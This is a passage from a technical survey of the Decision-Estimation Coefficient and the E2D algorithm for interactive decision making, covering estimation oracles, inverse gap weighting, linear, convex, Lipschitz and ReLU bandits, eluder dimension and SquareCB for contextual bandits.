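The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the class, written co(𝓜). With this oracle, the regret bound must use the largest DEC over all reference models in co(𝓜), while the adversary still picks only from 𝓜. For unrelated arms with arbitrary reward distributions, the hull adds nothing, because an average of reward distributions is again a reward distribution. In reinforcement learning, the hull does add models, because a mixture of Markov decision processes may not be a Markov decision process. Suppose an action always leads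 left in one process and always right in another. In an equal mixture of the two, the first move reveals which process is running and so determines all the later moves. The next state then depends on the history as well as on the current state.

Some oracles return estimates outside the hull co(𝓜). Foster and colleagues note that one can always project these back onto the hull without losing the bound on the expected estimation error, so the analysis only needs to cover estimates in the hull. Later work found that mixtures also belong in the lower bounds on regret, which suggests that their role is not just a by-product of this oracle.

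### Infinite classes

The bound log |𝓜| is useless for an infinite class, such as all triples of recovery probabilities. The standard remedy is to run the aggregating algorithm on a finite set of models that represents the class. An *ε-cover* is a set of models such that every M in 𝓜 is within squared Hellinger distance ε² of some member of the set, at every decision. With N(ε) for the size of the smallest cover, Foster and colleagues define

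est(𝓜, T) = min over ε of { log N(ε) + ε² · T }.

The first term bounds the error from aggregating over the cover. The second allows for up to ε² more error per round because the cover may not contain the true model.

Applying the algorithm directly to the cover can fail because log loss is unbounded. The model closest to the truth may give probability zero to an outcome that is possible but very unlikely. If that outcome occurs once, the model's weight drops to zero and stays there. The oracle therefore computes the weights from smoothed models, each blended with a small share of a flat distribution, and then applies those weights to the original models. Its estimates stay in co(𝓜), and the expected estimation error is of order est(𝓜, T) times a factor logarithmic in T and in an upper bound on the densities. The constant in the proof is 34, so the result is more useful for describing how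 the error grows than for predicting its size.

For a *parametric* class, which d numbers describe, log N(ε) is about d · log(1/ε). Choosing ε = 1/√T gives

est(𝓜, T) ≈ (d/2) · log T + 1.

With three unrelated recovery probabilities and 10,000 rounds, this is about 15.

*Nonparametric* classes are much larger, with log N(ε) of order ε^(−ρ) for some ρ > 0. The two terms balance at ε = T^(−1/(2+ρ)), which gives est(𝓜, T) of order T^(ρ/(2+ρ)). For 10,000 rounds, this is about 22 when ρ = 1 and 100 when ρ = 2. Even when exploration is easy, with the DEC at most C/γ, the regret bound is of order √(C · T · Est), so it grows like T^((1+ρ)/(2+ρ)), which is faster than √T.

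The cover must be accurate at every decision, including those the learner never plays. Foster and colleagues call this notion coarse and expect finer ones to improve the result. The lower bounds address whether regret has to depend on the size of the model class at all.

### Estimating mean rewards only

If E2D uses squared reward error instead of Hellinger distance, the oracle can predict the reward as a single number f̂ₜ(πₜ) and incur the *square loss* ( f̂ₜ(πₜ) − rₜ )². Given the decision, the expected loss of f̂ₜ exceeds that of the true mean f* by exactly ( f̂ₜ(πₜ) − f*(πₜ) )² for any noise distribution, so an oracle that predicts rewards almost as well as f* also estimates f* well.

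This oracle needs bounded rewards and a class 𝓕 of mean-reward functions that contains f*. It doesn't need a model of the noise or of any observations beyond the reward. If 𝓕 is finite, the oracle's error is of order log |𝓕|, even when the noise distribution is completely unknown and 𝓜 is therefore infinite.

Simple algorithms often suffice. For A unrelated arms, Foster and colleagues use the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth algorithm, an online form of regularized linear regression, which here is a slightly shrunken average of each arm's past rewards. Its expected squared error over T rounds is at most A · log T, and its running time per round is proportional to A. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) also uses squared error, for a version of E2D that protects data privacy. The oracle in that version must estimate the expected values of chosen functions of the outcome. The paper again builds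 it from Vovk's aggregation or from online mirror descent, a gradient-based method.

To show how much square loss can miss, Foster and colleagues construct a bandit in which the low-order digits of a reward identify the best arm. Every other arm has a normally distributed reward with mean 1/2 and variance 1. The best arm's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1/2 + Δ, but certain digits far after the binary point are then overwritten to encode the arm's index.

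If the overwriting starts at the 30th binary digit, it changes the reward by less than two billionths, so the squared reward error between a good and a bad arm remains about Δ². But the squared Hellinger distance rises from order Δ² to a constant. With 1,000 arms, the index takes about ten digits, and a bad arm's digits match its index by chance about once in a thousand plays. A learner that tries every arm once and retests the few that match can find the best arm with regret of around 500. A learner that uses only average rewards can at best guarantee worst-case regret of order √(AT) ≈ 32,000 over a million rounds.

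Nobody expects real rewards to contain such codes, but a general theory has to cover them.

### Can an ordinary estimator serve?

The aggregating algorithm stores a weight for every model, which is impossible for a class the size of a neural network's. Standard statistical practice is to compute a single best fit, by maximum likelihood or least squares. These are *offline* estimators, and their guarantee concerns the data they have already seen:

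Σ_{s<t} D( M̂ₜ(πₛ), M*(πₛ) ) ≤ β for every round t.

For finite classes, β is of order log |𝓜| with high probability. E2D, in contrast, needs M̂ₜ to be accurate at the next decision.

An estimator with no offline error can still have a large online error. For example, say there are 1,000 decisions, and each returns 0 or 1 without noise. Under M₀ every decision returns 0, and under Mᵢ only decision i returns 1. Suppose M₀ is true and the learner plays decisions 1 to 1,000 in order. In round t, the models M₀ and Mₜ to M₁₀₀₀ all fit the past data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may return Mₜ, which has no offline error but is wrong about decision t. If this happens in every round, the online error reaches 2,000, the maximum. The aggregating algorithm spreads its weight over all the remaining models and has an online error of at most log 1,001 ≈ 6.9.

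In *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) ask whether one can fix this without changing the estimator. In their framework, a converter receives the past decisions and the sequence of offline estimates, but not the outcomes, and must produce estimates with low online error.

This is statistically possible. Version Space Averaging keeps every model that is within β of each offline estimate on the decisions that preceded that estimate, then draws one of these models uniformly at random. It always keeps the true model. Any other remaining model and the true model are both close to the latest offline estimate on the past decisions, so they differ by at most a few multiples of β in total on those decisions. Each model can therefore contribute error of order β + 1 before it is removed.

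Now rank the models by how long they survive. While the k-th longest survivor is still present, at least k models are, so the method draws it with probability at most 1/k. The total error is then of order

(β + 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/|𝓜|) ≈ (β + 1) · log |𝓜|.

Foster, Han and colleagues prove that no converter can do much better in general. With β of order log |𝓜|, using an offline estimator raises the estimation error bound from order log |𝓜| to at most order log² |𝓜|. For 1,000 models, that is about 48 instead of 7, ignoring constants. Combined with E2D, this gives a regret bound of order log |𝓜| · √(C · T) when the DEC is at most C/γ, compared with √(C · T · log |𝓜|) for an online oracle.

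If the converter uses only the latest offline estimate, its error can grow with the number of models or decisions instead of the logarithm of the number of models. Storing all earlier estimates does not help if the converter does not also store the decisions. E2D uses only the latest estimate, so the conversion has to happen before the estimate reaches the decision rule.

The harder obstacle is computation. Version Space Averaging has to go through the whole class, and Foster, Han and colleagues show that this difficulty extends beyond their method. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, there are classes of yes-or-no predictors with perfect offline estimators for which every polynomial-time converter errs, on average, in at least a quarter of the rounds. The construction uses offline estimates outside the class,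 and the problem is open for estimators that always return a member of it.

In the special case of conditional density estimation, which is the task E2D poses, any efficient online algorithm that uses the raw outcomes can be converted into an efficient one that uses only offline estimates. The conversion uses the offline estimates to simulate outcomes at past decisions, then feeds them to the online algorithm. This works because samples from an estimate that is close to the truth in Hellinger distance are hard to distinguish from real outcomes. The result does not conflict with the hardness theorem, because the conversion requires an efficient online algorithm to start with.

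The conversion also weakens the statistical guarantee. If the online algorithm's error grows like log T, the converted error grows like √(β · T), up to logarithmic factors. With a DEC of at most C/γ, the regret bound then grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T.

Offline estimates work without any conversion in reinforcement learning problems that satisfy *coverability*, which means that at each step, a single distribution over states and actions covers every policy's visits up to a moderate factor. Foster, Han and colleagues show that the online error is then again of order √(β · T), apart from factors for the horizon and the coverability, and that this dependence on T is the best possible for unconverted estimates.

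Two later papers on online classification let the learner call an offline method on data sets it chooses, and treat the number of calls as a second quantity to keep small. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) studies how the number of calls trades off against the number of mistakes. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) extends the question to data that no function in the class fits perfectly.

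Another way around the problem is to change how the learner collects data. Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, point out that online oracles exist only for fairly limited classes and that nobody knows how to build them for deep networks. Their algorithm fixes one distribution over policies for a long block of episodes, instead of using round-by-round estimates as E2D does. The data within a block are therefore independent samples, and the ordinary offline guarantee applies.

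For finite numbers of states and actions, the algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If T is known in advance, it calls the estimator about H · log log T times, where H is the number of steps per episode. For 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, that is about 22 calls, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for E2D. For linear Markov decision processes, which can have infinitely many states, the regret bound is of order T^(3/4).

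Blocks of this kind suit environments that don't change over time. Offline regression is also enough for contextual bandits when the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Balagopalan and colleagues give an offline version of their partial-monitoring algorithm under the same condition, but their guarantee requires an online oracle when the contexts can arrive in any order.

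## Solving the minimax problem for bandits

In a bandit, the learner observes only a reward. E2D can then usually work with squared reward error, so a model matters only through its mean rewards. Write f̂ for the estimated mean rewards, f for the adversary's choice and a* for the best decision under f. In each round the learner needs a distribution p that keeps

max over f of E[ f(a*) − f(a) − γ · ( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ]

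small, where a is drawn from p. The difficulty depends on the class of reward functions. For unrelated arms, a short formula solves the problem exactly. For some other classes, every distribution does badly unless γ is astronomically large.

### Inverse gap weighting

Let â be the arm with the highest estimate, and let gap(a) = f̂(â) − f̂(a) be the estimated shortfall of arm a. Inverse gap weighting, the rule in SquareCB, sets

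p(a) = 1 / ( λ + 2γ · gap(a) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It lies between 1 and A. At λ = 1, arm â alone would have probability 1, and at λ = A no arm would have more than 1/A. The sum falls steadily as λ rises, so a computer can find λ by repeated halving.

For three arms with estimates 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, λ is about 1.67 at γ = 10 and 1.07 at γ = 100:

| Arm | Estimate | Gap | Probability at γ = 10 | Probability at γ = 100 |
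|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If the estimates are right, the learner loses 0.066 per round at γ = 10 and about 0.010 at γ = 100. An arm's share of this loss is gap(a) · p(a). This share grows with the gap but stays below 1/(2γ), because the learner plays an arm less often the worse it looks. Uniform exploration doesn't have this limit, because it plays every arm equally often.

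Foster and colleagues prove that this rule certifies a DEC of at most A/γ. The proof splits the regret into three parts:

E[ f(a*) − f(a) ] = E[ f̂(â) − f̂(a) ] + E[ f̂(a) − f(a) ] + [ f(a*) − f̂(â) ].

The first part is the regret from exploring, under the estimate. Arm â contributes nothing and each of the other A − 1 arms contributes less than 1/(2γ), so the total is at most (A − 1)/(2γ).

The second part is the amount by which the estimate overvalues the arms the learner plays. Since x ≤ 1/(2γ) + (γ/2) · x² for every number x, this part is at most

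1/(2γ) + (γ/2) · E[ ( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ].

What remains is the term that ruins the greedy rule, the possibility that the best arm is much better than its estimate. Rewrite it as [ f(a*) − f̂(a*) ] − gap(a*), and apply the same inequality with γ · p(a*) in place of γ. The result is at most

(γ/2) · p(a*) · ( f(a*) − f̂(a*) )² + 1/( 2γ · p(a*) ) − gap(a*).

The formula for p gives 1/p(a*) = λ + 2γ · gap(a*), so the last two terms add up to λ/(2γ), which is at most A/(2γ). If the best arm looks bad, the learner rarely plays it, so 1/p(a*) is large, but the gap term cancels the excess exactly. The squared error at a*, weighted by p(a*), is one term in the expected squared error over all arms, so it is at most that expectation.

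Adding everything up gives

E[ f(a*) − f(a) ] ≤ A/γ + γ · E[ ( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ],

which is the claim. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same bound holds for the DEC with squared Hellinger distance.

### The exact solution and a full regret bound

The constant in A/γ is loose. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the mean rewards can be any real numbers, replacing 2γ with 4γ in the formula solves the minimax problem exactly, and that its value is (A − 1)/(4γ) for any estimates.

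To see why, fix p and suppose the adversary wants arm a* to be the best. Its best reply sets every other arm 1/(2γ) below its estimate and raises a* by an amount that grows as p(a*) shrinks. The value of the game is then

f̂(a*) − E[ f̂(a) ] + 1/( 4γ · p(a*) ) − 1/(4γ).

Averaged over a* drawn from p, this equals (A − 1)/(4γ) for any p that gives every arm positive probability. The largest value can't be below the average, so no p can make it smaller than (A − 1)/(4γ). With the 4γ formula, the value is the same for every a*, so the largest value equals the average.

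In the example at γ = 10, the exact solution plays the arms with probabilities 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07, and its value is 0.05. The 2γ formula explores somewhat more than the exact solution does. The adversary does best against the formula by making arm 1 the best arm, which gives a value of 0.083. The general bound A/γ is 0.3.

For a full regret bound, suppose the class contains 1,000 candidate models, so that the aggregating algorithm keeps the expected estimation error below log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With 3 arms and 10,000 rounds, the 2γ formula gives

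Reg ≤ 30,000/γ + 6.9 · γ.

The two terms are equal at γ ≈ 66, and regret is then at most about 910. With the exact solution, the first term drops to 5,000/γ, so the best γ is about 27 and the bound is about 371.

In the two-armed example where greedy play fails, the estimates are 1/2 and 0, but the second arm's true mean is 3/4. At γ = 66, inverse gap weighting plays the second arm with probability 0.015, which adds about 0.0084 to the estimation error in every round. An oracle whose total error stays below 6.9 must therefore correct the mistake within about 820 rounds, whereas under greedy play the mistake could last forever.

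If the learner knows nothing about the arms, and so can't narrow the candidates to a small class, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth oracle has an error of up to A · log T, and the regret bound is of order A · √(T · log T). For 100 arms and a million rounds, that is about 370,000, while the best possible order, √(AT), gives 10,000. Foster and colleagues mention that a more careful analysis of the same approach lowers the bound to order √(AT · log A), or about 21,000. They derive this rate by a different argument, which starts by reversing the order of play.

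### Letting the adversary move first

In the minimax problem, the adversary picks a model after seeing p. In the *dual* problem, it first commits to a probability distribution μ over models. The learner sees μ and then picks p:

max over μ, min over p, of E[ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ · ( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ].

Here f is drawn from μ, a is drawn independently from p, and a_f is the best arm under f. Moving second can only help the learner, so the dual value is at most the DEC. The two are equal by the minimax theorem under mild conditions, such as finitely many decisions and bounded rewards.

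Any bound on the dual value is therefore a bound on the DEC. The dual is often easier to bound because μ is a prior, and Bayesian statistics already has strategies for a learner who knows the prior. One is posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), which draws one model from μ and plays that model's best arm. It therefore plays each arm with the probability, under μ, that the arm is best. After the three patients in the treatment example, the models had weights 3/5, 2/15 and 4/15, so posterior sampling would choose the three treatments with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.13 and 0.27.

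Foster and colleagues bound the dual value with a decoupling argument from Russo and Van Roy's analysis of posterior sampling. Let f̄(a) be the average of f(a) under μ. The arm a that the learner plays is independent of f, so its expected reward is E[ f̄(a) ]. Posterior sampling gives a the same distribution as a_f, so this equals E[ f̄(a_f) ], and the expected regret is

E[ f(a_f) − f̄(a_f) ].

This is an error at the arm that is best under f itself. The penalty in the game counts errors at an arm drawn independently of f. To get from one to the other, multiply and divide by √p(a_f) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

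E[ f(a_f) − f̄(a_f) ] ≤ √( E[ 1/p(a_f) ] ) · √( E[ p(a_f) · ( f(a_f) − f̄(a_f) )² ] ).

Because a_f has distribution p, the expectation of 1/p(a_f) is the number of arms with positive probability, which is at most A. The expectation under the other root is at most V, the expected squared error at an independently drawn arm. Regret is therefore at most √(A · V).

In the treatment example, posterior sampling loses 1/4 whenever it picks the wrong treatment, so its expected loss is 0.138. V is 0.0132, and the bound √(3 · 0.0132) is 0.199.

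Measuring the error from f̂ instead of the average f̄ can only increase it. Let I be this larger error. The value of the game is then at most √(A · I) − γ · I, which is at most A/(4γ) for any I. Posterior sampling therefore gives nearly the same bound on the value as the exact solution, without requiring a formula for the probabilities.

The argument proves that a good distribution exists for a learner without a prior, so E2D has the corresponding regret bound if it can solve the original minimax problem. However, the argument doesn't identify that distribution. Posterior sampling responds to one known μ, while E2D needs a single p that works against every model. Computing the worst μ and choosing a best response to it isn't enough. In rock–paper–scissors, every move is a best response to an opponent who plays all three equally often, but an opponent who notices that a player always picks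 rock can win by playing paper.

A learner with a trustworthy prior can do more. Foster and colleagues give a Bayesian version of E2D that updates the prior after every round, groups the models by their best decision, and chooses p to minimize the average of the objective instead of its maximum. The estimation term in its regret bound is γ · log(number of possible best decisions), so the number of models drops out. For A unrelated arms, this gives expected regret of order √(AT · log A), or about 180 for 3 arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Since it optimizes instead of matching probabilities, the algorithm can also play revealing decisions that posterior sampling would never touch. (Information-directed sampling is a close relative.)

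Foster and colleagues reverse the order of play for the whole T-round problem and conclude that some algorithm without a prior achieves the same rate. This proof is also non-constructive, but later work on adversarial environments produced an explicit algorithm.

### Linear bandits

A web page with 20 optional elements has 2²⁰ possible layouts, about a million. Treating them as unrelated arms gives a useless bound, since (A − 1)/(4γ) is about 2,600 at γ = 100 and no loss can exceed 1. But if each element adds a fixed amount to the mean reward, 20 numbers determine all the differences in mean reward between layouts. In a *linear bandit*, each decision a has a known feature vector φ(a) of length d, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ with an unknown weight vector θ.

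The way from unrelated arms to linear bandits runs through another description of inverse gap weighting. The 4γ formula is also the distribution that maximizes

E[ f̂(a) ] + (1/(4γ)) · Σₐ log p(a).

At the maximum, f̂(a) + 1/(4γ · p(a)) must be the same for every arm, and solving for p(a) recovers the formula. The sum of logarithms acts as a barrier that gives every arm positive probability, because it goes to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) noticed that SquareCB's rule approximately solves a problem of this kind, and used this to extend the rule to infinite sets of actions.

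Their extension replaces the sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a determinant. In the form that Foster and Rakhlin give, the learner chooses p to maximize

E[ f̂(a) ] + (1/(4γ)) · log det C,

where C is the covariance matrix of the features φ(a) when a is drawn from p. The determinant measures how widely the features spread, and it is zero if they fail to vary in some direction. The barrier therefore requires exploration in every direction of feature space, which may take only a few of the million layouts.

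This *log-determinant rule* certifies a DEC of at most d/(4γ), here 0.05 for the layouts at γ = 100. To see why, write φ̄ for the mean feature vector under p, and for any decision b let

q(b) = ( φ(b) − φ̄ )ᵀ C⁻¹ ( φ(b) − φ̄ ),

which measures how poorly p covers the direction of b. At the maximum, moving a little probability to b cannot raise the objective, which means that

f̂(b) − E[ f̂(a) ] + (1/(4γ)) · ( q(b) − d ) ≤ 0.

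An adversary that makes b the best decision can reach a value of at most f̂(b) − E[ f̂(a) ] + q(b)/(4γ). By the inequality above, this is at most d/(4γ).

Foster and Rakhlin also describe a more explicit construction that uses a *G-optimal design*. This is a distribution over decisions that covers the feature space evenly enough that φ(b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(b) is at most d for every b, where Σ is the average of φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ under the design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that such a design exists for every compact set of features that spans the space. For unrelated arms, the design is the uniform distribution.

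A learner could play the design with a small fixed probability and the greedy decision otherwise, but its regret would grow like T^(2/3). A better method first divides each feature vector by √(1 + (γ/d) · gap(a)), so that decisions with low estimates count for less, and computes the design for the rescaled vectors. It then mixes this design equally with the greedy decision and applies inverse gap weights to the mixture. This bounds the DEC by order d/γ, which gives regret of order √T.

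A linear reward function has d unknown parameters, so standard online regression keeps Est to order d · log T. E2D then has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this when the decisions and the weight vectors both range over a ball.

Computation is harder with so many decisions. Foster, Gentile and colleagues report a running time per round proportional to the number of available actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) develops algorithms whose running time does not depend on that number when the actions are linearly structured, and tests them on data sets with millions of actions.

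### Convex bandits

In bandit convex optimisation, the decision is a point in a d-dimensional convex set and the loss is a convex function of that point. In terms of rewards, the function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Each round, the learner chooses one point and sees a noisy value of the function there, but not its slope. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) gives the example of a chef who varies the oven temperature and baking time to make the best soufflé, and learns only how good each soufflé turned out.

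Foster and colleagues derive a DEC bound of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithmic factors, from a 2020 result by Lattimore. That result is Bayesian and provides a good reply to every prior, so the bound doesn't give E2D an explicit distribution to play. The logarithm of the number of relevant decisions is of order d, so the regret bound is of order √(d⁴ · d · T) = d^(5/2) · √T.

Later algorithms do better. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order d^(7/2) · √T when an adversary may change the loss function in every round. The paper also achieves d^(3/2) · √T when the loss function is fixed, as in E2D. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) achieves this lower rate for changing losses as well.

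Their algorithm draws each decision from a normal distribution, uses the single observed loss to estimate the slope and curvature of a smoothed version of the loss function, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution accordingly. This takes polynomial time and doesn't require solving a minimax problem over models. In ten dimensions, d^(5/2) is about 316 and d^(3/2) is about 32, so the E2D bound for convex bandits is too high by at least a factor of ten. The slack could be in the DEC estimate, the estimation term, or both.

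There is little room left for improvement, because Rajaraman and Han (2026) prove in *The Price of Hidden Curvature* that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d^(4/3) · √T once T is at least of order d^(10/3). GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under the authors' guidance.

The hard loss functions combine a bowl, whose lowest point is the learner's target, with a narrow tube that runs through the decision space in an unknown direction. Outside the tube, a steep wall hides the shape of the bowl. The learner has to use rounds to find the tube before it can learn much about the target. Convex bandits are therefore strictly harder than linear ones. Ignoring logarithms, the best upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of d^(1/6), or about 1.5 in ten dimensions.

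### Lipschitz and ReLU bandits

Choosing a dose on a line is an example of a Lipschitz bandit, in which the mean rewards of two decisions differ by at most the distance between them. Foster and colleagues reduce this problem to one with unrelated arms. They choose a grid so that every decision is within ε of a grid point, then apply inverse gap weighting only to the grid points.

Ignoring all other decisions costs at most ε per round. In a d-dimensional space the grid needs about ε^(−d) points, so the value of the game is at most

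ε + ε^(−d)/γ.

With ε = γ^(−1/(d+1)), the two terms are equal and the DEC is at most 2 · γ^(−1/(d+1)). For a dose on a line at γ = 100, the spacing parameter is 0.1, the grid has ten points and the DEC is at most 0.2. To guarantee the same 0.2 in ten dimensions, the learner would need γ = 10¹¹, and γ also multiplies the estimation error in the regret bound. No algorithm can beat the resulting regret rate, so a better grid would not improve it.

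ReLU bandits are worse, even though their reward functions have only d unknown parameters. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(x, 0), a common building block of neural networks. The decision a and the unknown vector θ both lie in the d-dimensional unit ball, and the mean reward is

f(a) = max( ⟨θ, a⟩ − b, 0 )

for a known number b. With b = 1/2 and θ of length 1, the best decision is a = θ, with reward 1/2. The reward is zero everywhere except in a small cap around θ. In high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to θ, and a random direction falls in the cap with probability at most e^(−d/8). In 100 dimensions that is less than one in 260,000. Outside the cap, the learner observes only noise around zero, which gives no hint of where to look.

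Foster and colleagues show that for d ≥ 16 some reference model in the class has a DEC of at least

min{ e^(d/8)/(24γ), 1/8 }.

In 100 dimensions, the DEC stays at 1/8 or more until γ reaches about 89,000. A smaller γ gives E2D a regret bound of at least T/8, and a larger γ makes the estimation term huge. Every algorithm must have regret that is either exponential in d or proportional to T. If the reward is instead *minus* this ReLU function, it is concave, and the bounds for convex bandits apply.

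The table lists the rates without logarithmic factors, except for the √(log A) in the first row, and shows constants only in the DEC column where the sources give them.

| Problem | DEC | Regret bound via the DEC | Best known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unrelated arms | (A − 1)/(4γ) | √(AT · log A) | √(AT) |
| Linear, d features | at most d/(4γ) | d · √T | d · √T |
| Convex, d dimensions | at most order d⁴/γ | d^(5/2) · √T | d^(3/2) · √T; lower bound d^(4/3) · √T |
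| Lipschitz, d dimensions | order γ^(−1/(d+1)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
| ReLU, d dimensions | at least 1/8 for γ up to e^(d/8)/3 | order T until T is exponential in d | order T until T is exponential in d |

### Eluder dimension and star number

Computing the DEC for every new class takes a lot of work, so researchers often use simpler quantities that bound it. The best known is the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to analyze UCB. It measures how often a class of functions can surprise a learner who has already collected data.

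Let f* be the true reward function. The eluder dimension at scale Δ is the length of the longest sequence of decisions that satisfies the following condition for some tolerance Δ′ ≥ Δ. For each decision in the sequence, the class contains a function f that differs from f* by more than Δ′ at that decision, even though its squared differences from f* at all *earlier* decisions add up to at most Δ′². Such a function fits the earlier decisions well but is still wrong about the next one.

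If this number is small, UCB can make only a few large mistakes. Whenever it plays a decision about which the plausible functions still disagree widely, that decision must be largely independent of the earlier ones, and the class allows only a limited number of these.

The *star number* has almost the same definition, except that f must be close to f* at all *other* decisions in the sequence, including later ones. This condition is stricter, so the star number is never larger than the eluder dimension.

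The star number can be far smaller than the eluder dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions, numbered 1 to 1,000, and a decision pays 1 if its number is at or above an unknown threshold between 1 and 1,000, and 0 otherwise. If the true threshold is 1, every decision pays 1. When the decisions are considered in the order 999, 998, ..., 1, a threshold just above each decision gives the correct payoff for all the earlier ones and the wrong payoff for that one, so the eluder dimension is 999. The star number is only 2, because a threshold that gives the wrong payoff for one decision also does so for every decision between that decision and the true threshold, so only the two decisions on either side of the true threshold can be singled out.

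Foster and colleagues prove that for any Δ > 0 the DEC is, up to a constant factor, at most

Δ + e · log²(γ)/γ and also at most Δ + s² · log²(γ)/γ,

where e is the eluder dimension and s the star number, each taken at scale Δ and for the worst choice of f*. The proof uses posterior sampling again. For unrelated arms, the price of decoupling a model from its own best arm was A, and here a quantity that both e and s² control takes the place of A. The regret bounds are of order √(e · T) and s · √T, up to logarithmic factors. Because s enters squared, the star number gives the better bound only when it is well below the eluder dimension, as it is for the thresholds.

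A small value of either number is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. In the threshold problem, decision 1,000 has reward 1 under every model, so the learner can play it forever with no regret, and the DEC is zero. The eluder dimension of 999 reflects how hard it would be to learn the whole reward function, which the learner doesn't need to do.

Convex bandits are a less contrived example of the same thing. Foster and Rakhlin consider the concave reward functions f(a) = 1 − max(⟨θ, a⟩, 0), for which the eluder dimension grows exponentially with d. The star number also grows exponentially with d for convex bandits in general. A guarantee based on either number would not distinguish these problems from ReLU bandits, even though the DEC of convex bandits is at most of order d⁴/γ.

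## Contextual bandits with regression oracles

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a description of the current case, the *context* xₜ, before it picks one of A actions and observes that action's reward. The context could be a patient's record or a news site visitor's profile. The mean reward f*(x, a) depends on both the context and the action, and regret compares the learner with a policy that takes the best action in every context.

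Running a separate bandit for each context would waste most of the data. With 1,000 types of patient, three treatments and 10,000 patients, each type comes up about ten times, and the regret guarantee is of order √(3 · 1,000 · 10,000) ≈ 5,500, more than half the maximum. If the records are detailed enough, no context repeats. The learner therefore needs a class 𝓕 of reward functions that links rewards across contexts, such as linear functions of the patient's measurements or a neural network. With 1,000 candidate functions in 𝓕, the guarantee improves to order √(3 · 10,000 · log 1,000) ≈ 455, regardless of the number of contexts.

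### One minimax problem per context

If the contexts come from a fixed distribution, the standard form of E2D already covers this problem. The decision is a policy that assigns an action to every context, and the context is part of the observation. But 1,000 types of patient and three treatments give 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Foster and colleagues therefore also give a contextual version of E2D, which chooses an action only for the context at hand. Round t goes as follows:

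1. The learner observes the context xₜ.
2. The oracle returns an estimate f̂ₜ of the whole reward function, based on the data from all earlier contexts.
3. The learner solves the minimax problem for this context alone. The reference model is f̂ₜ(xₜ, ·), and the adversary picks from 𝓕ₓ, the set of functions f(xₜ, ·) with f in 𝓕.
4. The learner draws an action from the solution and passes the context, action and reward to the oracle.

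The regret proof is the same as before, with the DEC for xₜ in round t, and it gives

Reg ≤ T · maxₓ dec_γ(𝓕ₓ) + γ · Est.

In this argument, each round's minimax problem is separate from the others. In *Beyond UCB*, Foster and Rakhlin note that the decision rule works as if an adversary chose new mean rewards in every round. Only the oracle generalizes from one context to another.

An adversary can therefore choose the contexts, even in response to the learner's earlier actions, as long as the mean reward for a given context and action never changes. But the oracle then has to predict well on every sequence of contexts and actions.

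Solving the minimax problem exactly may be infeasible even for a single context. In partial monitoring, the objective is not jointly concave in the adversary's choices, so Balagopalan and colleagues use explicit rules with proven guarantees instead. When the feedback from two competing actions is enough to compare their losses, as in the choice between a cheap and an expensive language model, a form of inverse gap weighting gives regret of order √T. Sometimes the comparison requires a third action. For example, a spam filter may learn an email's true label only by paying the recipient to classify it. If that costs more than half as much as a mistake, asking never has the lowest expected loss, and the best possible rate is T^(2/3), which Balagopalan and colleagues achieve with an ε-greedy rule.

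### SquareCB

With A unrelated actions, the problem for each context is an ordinary bandit game, which inverse gap weighting solves approximately. SquareCB uses a version that avoids searching for the normalizing constant. It plays each action other than the greedy one with probability 1/(A + γ · gap(a)) and gives the remaining probability to the greedy action.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with a suitable γ, the regret is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

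4√(A · T · Reg_sq) + 8√(A · T · log(2/δ)).

Here Reg_sq is the oracle's square-loss regret, the most by which its total squared prediction error can exceed that of the best function in 𝓕. For a finite class, some oracles keep this below 2 log |𝓕|. With 10 actions, 1,000 functions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the regret bound is then about 105,000, or roughly 0.1 units of reward per round.

Any improvement in the online regression bound also improves SquareCB's regret bound. For linear functions of d features, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth algorithm has square-loss regret of order d · log(T/d), so SquareCB has regret of order √(d · A · T · log(T/d)). Online gradient descent has square-loss regret of order √T, which gives SquareCB regret of order √A · T^(3/4). This bound grows faster with T but does not depend on the number of features. Ignoring constants, gradient descent gives the better guarantee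 at 1,000 features and a million rounds.

In an ordinary bandit whose best arm leads by a fixed margin, good algorithms have regret that grows only like log T. Foster and Rakhlin also show that no contextual bandit algorithm can guarantee this in general while keeping regret logarithmic in the number of candidate functions. They construct a contextual problem with two actions, noiseless rewards and at most √(2T) candidate functions, in which the best action leads by more than 1/4 in every context. Every algorithm has regret of at least √T/16 on some function in the class. UCB and posterior sampling can benefit from a margin, but their regret may then grow with the number of functions instead of its logarithm.

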